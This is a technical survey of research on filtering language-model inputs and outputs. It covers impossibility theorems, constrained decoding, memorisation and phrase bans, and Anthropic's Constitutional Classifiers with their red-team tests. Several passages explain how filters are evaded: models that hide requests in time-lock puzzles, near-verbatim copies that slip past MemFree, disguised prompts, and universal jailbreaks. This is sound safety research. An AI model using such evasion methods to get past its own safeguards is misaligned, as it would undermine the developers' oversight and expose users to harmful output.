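Their main theorem is about filters that check prompts to an untrusted model and run much faster than the model does. For any varied source of innocent prompts that the filter must let through, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell apart from the innocent ones. This holds even if the filter's builders can query the model as much as they like during training.

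The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are sealed messages that are quick to make but take a set number of computing steps to open. Using many processors at once doesn't speed up the opening. If a puzzle takes more steps than the filter can run but fewer than the model can, the model can act on a message that the filter can't detect. Ball and colleagues think this difference in speed is realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model could replace the model if it were trusted, and would itself need checking if it weren't. They also prove versions that don't rely on the difference in speed, in which the model holds a secret key and no filter that runs in feasible time succeeds.

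A filter on the model's answers might still catch what the prompt filter missed, since the model may respond to a hidden request with openly harmful text. So the theorem about prompts doesn't by itself show that the usual practice of checking both fails. Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about outputs. For every model, there is a standard of harm and a second model with a similar running time whose outputs are harmful by that standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model.

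That theorem depends heavily on its standard of harm, which represents what would happen if somebody acted on the output. Neither the model nor the filter has access to this standard. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients. They accept that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

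The proof hides the harmful content in a puzzle that takes exponentially longer to solve than the model takes to run. A human reader couldn't solve it either. The theorem is therefore a better model of a plan whose bad effects nobody can foresee by studying it, and doesn't describe weapon instructions that somebody could read and follow.

Filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them have similar limits. Ball and colleagues conclude from these results that intelligence can't be separated from judgment, and that safety has to involve the model's internals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes having an AI system without goals of its own check an agent's actions. Ball and colleagues criticise this proposal by asking why anyone would use the agent if the checker is as capable. One answer is that checking is often easier than producing. For example, people can follow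 proofs they couldn't have found. The theorems show that checking isn't always easier, which is a good reason not to rely on it. But they prove only that judgment outside the model can fail, and give no evidence that judgment built into the model would succeed.

### Learning the forbidden set from examples

The results so far assume the policy is given, but developers usually have only examples of what they want and don't want, and must learn the rest of the policy from them.

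Mark Gold introduced a mathematical version of this problem in 1967, in which a "language" is an infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks one language, K, from an infinite list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time, so that every string in K eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses which language is K, but it is never told whether it is right. The learner identifies K in the limit if, from some point on, its guesses are always correct.

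Gold proved that this is impossible in general. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, illustrate the reason with sets of integers. Suppose K is either all the integers or all the integers from some starting point upwards. The adversary shows −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards", which it must eventually do because that could be the truth. The adversary then reveals −2 and repeats the process. If this continues forever, the adversary reveals every integer, so K is all the integers and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

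Kleinberg and Mullainathan's main result is that producing new strings from K is much easier than naming K. In the example, the learner can keep offering larger positive integers. They prove that for every countable list of candidates, there is an algorithm that produces only new strings from K after finitely many steps.

*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a forbidden set. The adversary now picks a wanted language K and a harmful language H, which may overlap, and reveals labelled examples of both. The learner must eventually produce only new strings from K \ H, which is what remains of K after H is subtracted. If K \ H is empty or finite, the learner must eventually output nothing.

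They prove that this task is at least as hard as identifying a language, and so impossible in general. Examples of harm are of limited help, because a string the adversary has shown as wanted may later turn out to be harmful too.

Their proof uses a hypothetical safe generator to compare candidate languages. The learner treats one candidate as the wanted language and another as the harmful one. If the generator finds a string in the first but not the second, the first isn't contained in the second. The learner can then sort the candidates that fit the examples, putting each one before any that contain it, and guess the first.

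This last step looks incomplete because it assumes that the examples eventually rule out every candidate smaller than the true language. If there are infinitely many such candidates, some can remain at every stage. This happens with the integers above, where identification fails even though it is obvious which candidate contains which.

The impossibility doesn't depend on that step, because Anastasopoulos and colleagues also prove it directly. To illustrate the idea, suppose every whole number is wanted, and the harmful ones are either all whole numbers, or all odd numbers plus the even numbers up to some limit. If the adversary has labelled only the odd numbers and the even numbers up to 10 as harmful, the learner must eventually start offering larger even numbers, which are safe if the limit is 10. Once it does, the adversary labels those as harmful too and continues with a higher limit.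 If this goes on forever, every number is harmful, so the learner should have offered none, but it kept offering them.

This argument depends on the rule about silence. Anastasopoulos and colleagues claim that the problem is just as hard when the learner may output anything once no safe strings are left, but they support that claim only with the comparison argument.

They also find cases where safe generation is possible:

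- Every possible pair of wanted and harmful languages leaves infinitely many safe strings. The learner can then assume the narrowest wanted language and the widest harmful one that fit the examples, and anything left over is safe.
- The overlap between K and H is finite. The learner only has to produce new strings, and the adversary will eventually have shown every string in the overlap.
- Both languages can be identified from examples, and the learner can also ask whether removing one set from another leaves anything. Neither condition is enough alone.

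A simple forbidden set, such as all strings containing the word "bomb", should be easy to avoid. It is harder when harm is defined so broadly that it might cover every output we want. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that safety is achievable if defined narrowly, but may not be if defined too generously.

### Never wrong, or never narrow

Assuming the widest possible harmful set keeps the learner safe but gives up many acceptable strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed the same problem without any forbidden set. Their algorithm produces strings outside K at first, then avoids them by drawing on an ever thinner part of K.

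Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, show that this trade-off is unavoidable in most cases. They call a generator consistent if, with enough training examples, it produces only valid new strings. It has breadth if it can produce all of them. They prove that if a list of candidates can't be identified in the limit, no generator from a large class achieves both. The class includes every generator that writes one token at a time, as today's language models do.

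This is because one could use a generator with both properties to identify K, by checking which strings it can produce and comparing them with the candidates. Allowing the generator to miss finitely many valid strings doesn't make the task easier, provided its output eventually stabilises.

Avoiding filters doesn't remove the trade-off. Amer and colleagues prove that a model built to produce only true statements of arithmetic must fail to produce infinitely many of them. If a developer replaces a filter with a model trained never to say anything false, the over-blocking happens in the model instead.

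However, Kalavasis and colleagues prove that consistency and breadth are both achievable for every countable list of candidates if the learner also sees negative examples, which are strings labelled as outside K. They suggest that human feedback after the main training may provide such examples. This is encouraging for excluding outputs by example, but the examples must eventually cover everything undesired. In the safe generation problem they cover only the harmful language, and a developer's labelled data is a finite sample.

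### When telling good from bad is hard

The results about learning in the limit allow the learner unlimited examples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) instead relates how often a model outputs errors to how hard errors are to recognise. It divides plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and assumes that the training data contains only valid texts.

Imagine a test in which half the texts are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. We can use the model itself as the judge, and count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

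generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures how much the model's total probability for texts above the threshold differs from the training distribution's. It is small for a well-calibrated model.

To see why this holds, suppose the judge wrongly accepts a share f of the errors and rejects a share m of the valid texts. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so together these errors make up at least f of its output. A calibrated model also produces texts below the threshold about m of the time. Valid texts below the threshold can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, so the rest of those texts are errors. The model's total error rate is therefore at least f + m, which is twice the classification error, minus the two correction terms.

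At least 19% of a model's output is false if errors outnumber valid texts by a hundred to one, the model is perfectly calibrated, and the judge is wrong 10% of the time. This is true even though the training data contained no errors. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular language models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none got it right.

The bound applies to a model without a filter. It suggests that a model's own probabilities are a poor basis for a filter, because the model also produces falsehoods where those probabilities fail to separate true from false. The bound doesn't limit a filter that can look up a library catalogue, because that filter has information the model lacks. A model can also escape the bound by answering "I don't know". It then no longer imitates its training data, which makes δ large.

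### How often a filter has to fail

A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them rarely, as Amer and colleagues show. The probabilities of all texts add up to 1, so some finite list of texts covers more than 99% of what a model produces in ordinary use. Consider a filter that passes the permitted texts on that list and blocks everything else. It never passes a forbidden text, and it blocks a permitted one less than 1% of the time. Such a filter exists for every policy, including undecidable ones, and the same argument works for any figure below 100%, so undecidability alone doesn't force any particular error rate in ordinary use. There is again no general method for building the filter, since somebody would have to know the correct verdict for every text on the list.

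Results about learning in the limit also don't limit how many mistakes come first. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) gives a bound for plain generation, where there is no harmful language to avoid. With a finite list of N candidates, its algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes. For a million candidates, that is at most 19 invalid strings, however long it takes for the last one to appear. The result does not give a comparable bound for safe generation.

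The cryptographic theorems prove that models exist which defeat efficient filters, though Ball and colleagues concede that the ones they construct are contrived. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. In 2016, attackers stole over 60 million dollars by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum blockchain contracts that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how likely ordinary training is to produce such a model. The theorems should worry developers filtering their own models less than someone filtering a model from a supplier they distrust, who might have built it to defeat filters.

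A low average error also gives limited protection against people who look for the exceptions. Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from someone trying to obtain a forbidden output, and half of them succeed. That one leak in 20,000 uses would barely affect the filter's average accuracy, but a service with a million uses a day would leak 50 forbidden outputs daily. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a rule against outputs defined by their meaning should state how many errors are acceptable, in what kind of use and against what kind of adversary, rather than demand that such outputs never appear. Whether a given filter meets that standard has to be measured.

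## If the undesired set is known, can a model sample cleanly from the rest?

Suppose a developer has a program that correctly determines whether the policy forbids any given text. This is realistic for some policies, such as a list of banned phrases or the required format of a data file. With such a program, rejection sampling achieves ideal subtraction, but it takes a lot of compute on prompts where most drafts are forbidden, because each draft takes about as much compute as a finished answer.

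The usual alternative is to apply the test while the model is writing. Before each token, the program blocks every token that would make a permitted text impossible, then scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. This wastes no drafts and every finished text passes the test, but it doesn't achieve ideal subtraction.

### Why token blocking distorts the remainder

A model might begin its answers with the word A or the word B, with equal probability. After A, 90% of the continuations are forbidden, and after B, 10% are. Permitted answers that begin with A then have a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and those that begin with B have 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Ideal subtraction preserves this 1:9 ratio, so A comes first 10% of the time. Token blocking allows both first words, because each can still lead to a permitted answer, so A comes first 50% of the time, five times as often as it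 should.

In general, let Zᵢ be the share of the next-token probability that survives blocking at step i. Token blocking gives a permitted text y the probability

b(y) = p(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

whereas ideal subtraction divides every p(y) by the same number, 1 − p(B). In the example, ideal subtraction doubles the probability of every permitted answer. Token blocking makes those that begin with A ten times as likely as before and those that begin with B only 1.11 times as likely. The texts that gain most are the ones that passed through places where nearly everything else was forbidden. Critics of filters expect errors to collect just outside the filter's edge, and token blocking moves probability there even when the edge is exactly where it should be.

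In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024), Park, Wang and colleagues asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1, and about 90% of its strings did. They then imposed a grammar, a set of formal rules for valid texts, that permitted only 00000 and the sixteen five-digit strings starting with 1. Under token blocking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The grammar allows a first digit of 0, but then the string must be 00000, to which the model had assigned almost no probability. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works out the same case for a model that assigns equal probability to all five-digit strings. Each of the 17 permitted strings should appear one time in 17, but token blocking produces 00000 half the time.

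The formula also shows that the error is bounded. No Z is greater than 1, so token blocking never makes a permitted text less likely than it was, and neither does ideal subtraction. The two methods differ only in how they redistribute the probability of the forbidden texts, so at most p(B) can be misallocated. That is at most 5% if a filter forbids 5% of the probability, but almost all of it can be misallocated if the filter forbids 95%.

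### What the exact correction needs

A program can still write one token at a time and achieve ideal subtraction if it weights each candidate token t by what is likely to follow it. After a prefix x, the weight is

p(t | x) × c(x, t)

where c(x, t) is the probability that the original model would finish with a permitted text after writing x and then t. In the example, c is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, which gives the correct odds of one to nine. Park and colleagues point out that token blocking amounts to replacing c with 1 whenever it is above 0. It takes into account whether a permitted ending is possible but not how likely one is.

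Computing c means summing the probabilities of all permitted continuations, and a few paragraphs can continue in more ways than any computer could list. Programs often avoid such sums by grouping similar cases. In a grammar of brackets, for instance, two prefixes that leave the same brackets open have the same valid endings. This doesn't help with a language model, because the probability of each token depends on every token before it, so the same ending can have quite different probabilities after two such prefixes.

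The same distortion occurs in speculative decoding, a popular way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that adding a grammar to this process produces the token-blocked distribution instead of the ideal one. It also gives an exact correction for some simple classes of grammar, such as balanced brackets.

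Kim and colleagues prove that training a new model to have the ideal distribution is impossible in general, assuming that P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems are hard to solve although their solutions are easy to check. Their proof uses a model that writes a puzzle followed by an attempted solution, and a filter that forbids wrong solutions. After ideal subtraction, only puzzles that have a solution can appear. If a fast next-token model had this distribution, the product of its token probabilities for a puzzle would be zero exactly when the puzzle had no solution. Computing that product would be a fast way to tell whether even a hard puzzle can be solved, which contradicts the assumption that P ≠ NP.

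This proves that some filters are hard, but not that a typical one is. Still, even banning a single word without distorting the rest requires some knowledge of what the model is likely to write later. Kim and colleagues consider a policy that forbids the token "bad". Removing it from the options at every step enforces the policy perfectly, but changes the relative odds of permitted texts, because some openings were much more likely than others to lead to "bad".

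### Remedies and their costs

Rejection sampling is the simplest method, and in the example with A and B it needs only two drafts on average. The other methods are for prompts where rejection sampling would need hundreds of drafts.

Park and colleagues propose an algorithm that starts as token blocking and learns from its own samples. Suppose the first draw begins with A, and forbidden continuations become recognisable at the second word. The algorithm blocks 90% of the probability at that word, so it lowers its estimate of c for A from 1 to 0.1. For the second draw, A has a weight of 0.05 and B still has 0.5, so A comes first about 9% of the time. Once a draw has begun with B, the estimate for B falls to 0.9, and the probability that A comes first reaches the ideal 10%.

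In longer texts the estimates improve gradually, never falling below the true values and converging on them with enough samples. But the first draw is no better than plain token blocking, and the estimates apply only to the prompt they were learned from. The method is therefore useful for drawing many samples from the same prompt, as when a programmer wants the best of a thousand candidate programs, but of little use for a chatbot that answers each question once. *AdapTrack* (2025) corrects the distortion within a single generation by going back and rewriting, depending on how much probability the constraint has just ruled out.

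Sequential Monte Carlo extends several partial texts in parallel. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023) applies it to language models, using about as much computation as beam search, a standard method that also extends several candidates at once. At each step, the program adds a permitted token to every partial text and multiplies that text's weight by Z, the share of probability the model gave to permitted tokens before blocking. It occasionally drops texts with low weights and copies those with high weights.

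If five of ten partial texts begin with A and five with B, then after the second word each A text has a weight of 0.1 and each B text has a weight of 0.9. The A texts make up 0.5 of the total weight of 5, which is the ideal 10%. A real run might start with seven A texts and three B texts, so the result is only approximate, but it gets closer to the ideal as the number of texts grows.

The weights also show when a text has become hard to continue. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, give the example of a rule that no word may have more than five letters. A model that has written "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" has not broken the rule, but it has almost no sensible way to continue. Z is tiny here, so the program will probably drop this text in favour of another.

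Calculating Z exactly means testing every token in the vocabulary at every step, and vocabularies often contain more than 100,000 tokens. Lipkin and colleagues avoid most of this work with adaptive rejection sampling. The program draws a token and tests it. If the token is forbidden, the program removes it from the options and draws again, until it finds a permitted one, which it keeps. It then continues drawing until it finds a second permitted token, which may be the same one again, and estimates

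Z ≈ (1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

where ψ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first success and n is the number rejected altogether. Individual estimates can be far off, but they are right on average. Suppose that after A there is one forbidden token with 90% of the probability and one permitted token with 10%. The estimate is then 0.05 in 90% of cases, 0.5 in 9% and 1 in 1%, which averages to the true value of 0.1. In practice the program typically tests only two or three tokens per step. On the one task where testing the whole vocabulary was feasible, adaptive rejection was about 50 times faster and no less accurate.

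Lipkin and colleagues compared these methods on five tasks, using 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure whether the output was correct or, for molecules, how much it resembled a drug.

| Task | No filter | Token blocking | Ten complete drafts, filtered | Sequential Monte Carlo, five texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.530 | 0.569 | 0.600 | 0.608 |
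| JSON data files | 0.683 | 0.781 | 0.845 | 0.903 |
| Formal planning goals | 0.032 | 0.180 | 0.205 | 0.528 |
| Molecules | 0.150 | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.568 |
| Text patterns | 0.570 | 0.993 | 0.781 | 0.990 |

Sequential Monte Carlo took roughly three to five times as long as token blocking. It helped most with planning goals. Its advantage on database queries was small, and the margins of error overlapped. It did not improve results on the last two tasks, where the step-by-step test was exact and blocked a token whenever no valid text could follow. In the other three tasks, the test was weaker and could miss such tokens.

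Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from escaping dead ends, and less from correcting the kind of imbalance in the A and B example. The scores can't confirm or rule this out, because they measure task success rather than distance from the ideal distribution. A text can match a required pattern perfectly even when some patterns appear far too often in the sample as a whole.

Kim and colleagues measured that distance directly. They train a second model to imitate the ideal distribution and then apply rejection sampling to its output, so the filter catches whatever the training missed. Let t be the trained model, s the share of its texts that pass the filter, and t′ the distribution of those that pass. For every permitted text, t′ is t divided by s, which gives

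KL(q‖t) = KL(q‖t′) − ln s

The left side is the trained model's distance from ideal subtraction, q. The first term on the right is the distortion that remains after filtering, and the second, −ln s, reflects the number of drafts the program needs, which is 1/s on average. Neither term can be negative, so bringing the trained model closer to q lowers the upper limit on both. For example, a model 0.9 nats from q needs at most about 2.5 drafts on average.

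With the two filters described earlier, which require the word "amazing" or a happy ending, training raised the share of accepted texts to 41.6% and 30.6%, respectively. The average number of drafts needed per accepted text fell from 435 to 2.4 for the first filter and from 200 to 3.3 for the second. Training used hundreds of thousands of samples or more, so it makes sense only for a filter that a service will use many times.

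Asking for the word in the prompt and filtering the results takes less compute. This also raised the acceptance rate, but it distorted the texts much more. "Amazing" tended to appear near the beginning, and the texts resembled each other. On a measure of shared five-word phrases, where lower means more varied, ideal samples scored 0.032, samples from the trained model 0.040, and samples from the prompted model 0.156. Every text in all three sets passed the filter, so a developer who checked only for forbidden output would have seen no difference.

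Some developers may not care about fidelity to the original model. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses rewards to train models to write better under token blocking. It improves on ordinary blocked output by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three model sizes, with no extra computation per answer. On two of the tasks, it matches or beats sequential Monte Carlo that uses ten times as much generation. Its reward depends on how probable the output is given the input and how easily the input can be reconstructed from the output. This favours good answers over preserving the original model's relative probabilities, which is sensible for translation into a formal language.

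### Blocking exact copies

At best, all these methods produce outputs that pass the test. Copying from the training data is a good case to study because a program can check whether a run of words occurs there, but people also object to inexact copies, which this check can miss.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter called MemFree. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether it would complete a run of ten tokens found in the training data. If so, MemFree removes that token and the program picks another. To save space, MemFree covers only runs that occur at least ten times in the data and stores them in a Bloom filter, a data structure that never misses a stored item but wrongly reports a match about 1% of the time. The Bloom filter takes up 1.6 gigabytes for an 800-gigabyte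 training set.

They tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on a public dataset. They took 30,000 passages from that dataset, gave the models the first 50 tokens of each and had them write the next 50. Without a filter, the largest model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced more than 12,000 passages word for word. With MemFree it reproduced four, all of which occurred fewer than ten times in the data and so weren't in the filter.

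Many of the other outputs were still copies by any ordinary standard. The model misspelled a word, changed the punctuation or wrote "&" for "and", then continued the memorised passage. Most outputs needed fewer than five changed tokens out of 50 to pass the filter. On BLEU, a measure of overlapping words that runs from 0 to 1, the outputs averaged about 0.6 against the original passages. Ippolito and colleagues counted a score above 0.75 as substantial copying, and every output they inspected above that level was unmistakably memorised. In 0.16% of cases, the filter made the output noticeably more similar to the original. They also found that GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant with a similar filter, could still produce memorised code with small changes.

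This is displacement, and token blocking encourages it. The program lets the model copy nine tokens freely and intervenes at the tenth, when nearly all the probability is on continuing the copy. It then gives that probability to the remaining alternatives, and the most likely of these is often a tiny variation. The exact correction would make the model less likely to start copying, because a faithful copy almost certainly leads to a forbidden run. But it wouldn't remove near-copies either, because the rule permits them. GPT-Neo always took the most probable token in this experiment, which makes small variations even more likely, so the results don't show how much a better sampling method would help.

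The filter enforced its rule almost perfectly, but the rule was the wrong one, and a broader rule is hard to write. Ippolito and colleagues note that code and English prose have different standards for copying, and that every new definition can be passed in another way. Their own threshold counts up to twice as many memorised outputs as exact matching does, but they doubt that people would agree with it in every case and warn that using it as a filter could block many acceptable texts.

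Even the narrow rule blocks ten-token runs that nobody minds, such as "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" and the names of American laws. To estimate the worst case, Ippolito and colleagues measured the share of reference answers in standard benchmarks that MemFree would interfere with. The share was 1.1% for one set of short factual questions, 18.5% for summaries of news articles, 88.6% for summaries of bills before Congress and 99.6% for a set of Russian sentences. GPT-Neo's vocabulary is based on English and splits Russian words into many small pieces, so ten tokens may cover only a common phrase.

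False alarms account for much of the high figures for long texts. A text of 200 tokens contains 191 runs of ten, and if each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 85%. In summaries of scientific papers from the arXiv repository, the filter matched only 1.4% of all runs, barely more than the false alarm rate, but at least one in 87% of the summaries. A low error rate per check can therefore affect most answers when a filter checks every token. Each false alarm does little harm because the program only replaces a token rather than discarding the answer, though replacing one token in the name of a law makes the name wrong.

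### Banning overused phrases

A developer may also want to ban the harmless but tiresome phrases that language models overuse, which critics call "slop". Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) compared 2,000 pieces of fiction by Gemma-3-12B, a mid-sized open model, with human writing in *Antislop*. The name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as common in the model's stories. They compiled lists of up to 8,000 overused words and phrases and tried four ways of suppressing them.

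The crudest method was to ban the first token of each phrase everywhere. If the tokens of "catatonic" are "cat" and "atonic", banning it this way also bans every other word that starts with the token "cat". The token blocking described above is more selective because it blocks a token only when no permitted text could follow. On a quality scale of 0 to 100, the model's stories scored 67.8 without any ban and 28 with 8,000 phrases banned by their first tokens, which made the text repetitive, misspelled and incoherent.

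After the model completes a banned phrase, their second method goes back to where the phrase began, makes its first token less likely and samples again. It multiplies that token's probability by 10⁻¹⁰ˢ, where s is a strength between 0 and 1. It also ignores candidates that are much less likely than the best one, so that it doesn't replace a cliché with nonsense. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry, "tapestry" is on the list, and s is 0.2. The word's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.0099. The next candidate, "mural", has a probability of 0.0005, which is below the cutoff of a tenth of the best candidate's probability, so the model writes "tapestry" anyway. At a strength of 0.4, this method removed 90% of the listed phrases from ordinary stories, but the model still used them when instructed to.

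At full strength, the program removed all the banned phrases, and the quality score rose slightly. But speed fell by 69% with 1,000 banned phrases and by 96% with 8,000. This isn't ideal subtraction either, because the program keeps everything written before the phrase, including the sentence that led up to it. It also penalises the phrase's first token at that point, even if a permitted phrase could begin with the same token. Judging by the quality scores, neither problem seems to do much harm in fiction, where there are many good ways to continue a sentence.

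The other two methods train the model so that it no longer needs the slow procedure. Each time the program goes back, it records the text so far, the rejected token and some acceptable alternatives. For a story about a princess, it might reject "Elara" and record "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde" as alternatives. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a standard way to train on such comparisons, makes the preferred token more likely relative to the rejected one. Paech and colleagues designed a gentler version, final token preference optimisation, or FTPO. For each alternative it applies the penalty

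ln(1 + e^(m − Δ))

where Δ is how far the alternative's score exceeds the rejected token's and m is the desired lead. The penalty fades as the lead approaches m and then switches off. Two further penalties keep scores close to their original values, loosely for the tokens being compared and tightly for all others.

| Training | Phrases on the list | Suppressed | Quality of short stories | Quality of long stories | Exam questions (MMLU) | Variety of vocabulary |
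|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 59.0% | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 55.9% | 101 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 59.2% | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 54.1% | 91 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 57.1% | 74 |

FTPO removed more of the banned phrases than DPO and did less damage. With 8,000 phrases banned, the DPO-trained model lost nearly half its score on long stories and a quarter of its variety. With the 2,000-phrase list, FTPO lowered the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, by about three points, so the abstract of *Antislop* overstates the result when it claims that FTPO maintains or improves performance on such tests. The MMLU score didn't fall with the 8,000-phrase list, so the loss doesn't simply grow with the number of bans.

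The safeguards in FTPO were essential. In a separate run without the automatic switch-off, suppression rose to 98%, but the quality score fell to 19.6 and the model repeated single words. Without the loose penalty on the compared tokens, quality fell to 39.7. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, was more fragile, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer and removed just 66% of the phrases. Other language models assigned all the quality scores, and Paech and colleagues call for human readers to repeat the assessment. Judge models with similar verbal habits might not penalize phrases that human readers find tiresome.

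The bans also seem to make models replace some banned phrases with new unwanted ones. Paech and colleagues cite a 2023 machine translation benchmark by Josef Jon and colleagues, in which models got around banned words by changing the spelling slightly or using closely related forms. Paech and colleagues' own software runs at least two rounds. After banning the first list, it has the model write again and looks for newly overused phrases. According to a comment in its settings, further rounds catch "slop that emerges after the initial set is banned", and two are enough to catch most of it.

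## What do the filters around deployed models miss and wrongly block?

A program can check whether a text contains a listed phrase, but nobody has a program that correctly recognises all help with making a chemical weapon. To enforce a ban on such help, developers train a second network, called a classifier, to estimate how likely a conversation is to break the ban, and place it between the main model and the user. The classifier will miss some violations and block some harmless conversations, so developers have to measure both kinds of error.

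### From a written policy to a filter

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses classifiers of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's staff built the first ones. The staff started with a "constitution" that lists harmful and harmless topics in plain English. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Sharma and colleagues consider the harmless list essential for limiting over-blocking.

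A language model without refusal training then writes prompts and answers for the topics on both lists. Other programs translate them, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The developers add a large pool of ordinary harmless text and train two classifiers on all of this text. One checks the user's prompt. The other estimates, after each token of the answer, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the program stops the answer.

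Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most test attacks while keeping false alarms below fixed limits. Under one limit, the classifiers could raise the rate of wrong refusals on a set of ordinary conversations by at most half a percentage point.

### The first large test

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a grading program compared those answers with an unprotected model's. None of the 113 reports reached half the unprotected model's detail on all ten questions, though nine did so on more than six. No report matched the unprotected model's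 full detail on more than five questions.

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker needs ten detailed answers and has an independent 60% chance of getting each one, they get all ten only 0.6% of the time. But the chances may not be independent, since a method that works on one question often works on similar ones. An attacker can also try again after a failure. Sharma and colleagues present their own version of this calculation only as an illustration.

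The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a real service. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests with unfamiliar attacks, it blocked over 95%, compared with 14% for the model's refusal training alone. But Sharma and colleagues didn't have people attack this version, so the thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak apply to the prototype, not to the version with the low refusal rate. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers had found one universal jailbreak.

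One report in the original test seemed to be a complete success, but a software error had caused it. The program kept sending the user up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer, even though the classifier was right.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Further tests showed that attackers could disguise harmful content so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful alone. The disguises also made the model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that one disguise cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, while another cut it only to 49%. An attacker who gets through this way may receive bad advice, but the gap between the two scores suggests that people could find disguises that weaken the model even less.

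Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the prompt. It takes 50% more compute to run than the older pair of classifiers. To reduce this, they first screened conversations with a check that uses less compute, and sent only the suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

In the final design, the first check is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the hidden representations the main model already computes for the text. This requires almost no extra computation. If the sum is high, the program also runs a separate language model as a classifier and combines the two scores. Combining a probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, whose mistakes overlap more.

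The labels used to train the probe apply to whole conversations. If two conversations begin with the same harmless question and only one becomes dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm for the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues give more weight to the parts of a conversation where the probe's estimate is highest, so it can rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also average its scores over 16 tokens so that a single stray value doesn't block an answer.

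Human testers attacked each design with eight questions about weapons. An attack counts here as a serious leak if, on more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as the unprotected model's.

| Design | Attempts | Serious leaks | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
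| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Compute is shown relative to the first row. The saving is large, and Anthropic says the final system uses about 1% of the compute needed to run the model.

The evidence on leaks is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues describe the final design as the most robust of the four. Testers found one serious leak in 198,000 attempts, but if leaks occurred at random, they would have found one or none about half the time even if the design leaked at the same rate as the two-stage design without a probe. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for that earlier two-stage design, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

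Cunningham and colleagues contrast their final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from something other than the new architecture. They measured the 0.05% by having the final system score a month of real conversations in the background, without blocking any.

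### Why most flags can be wrong

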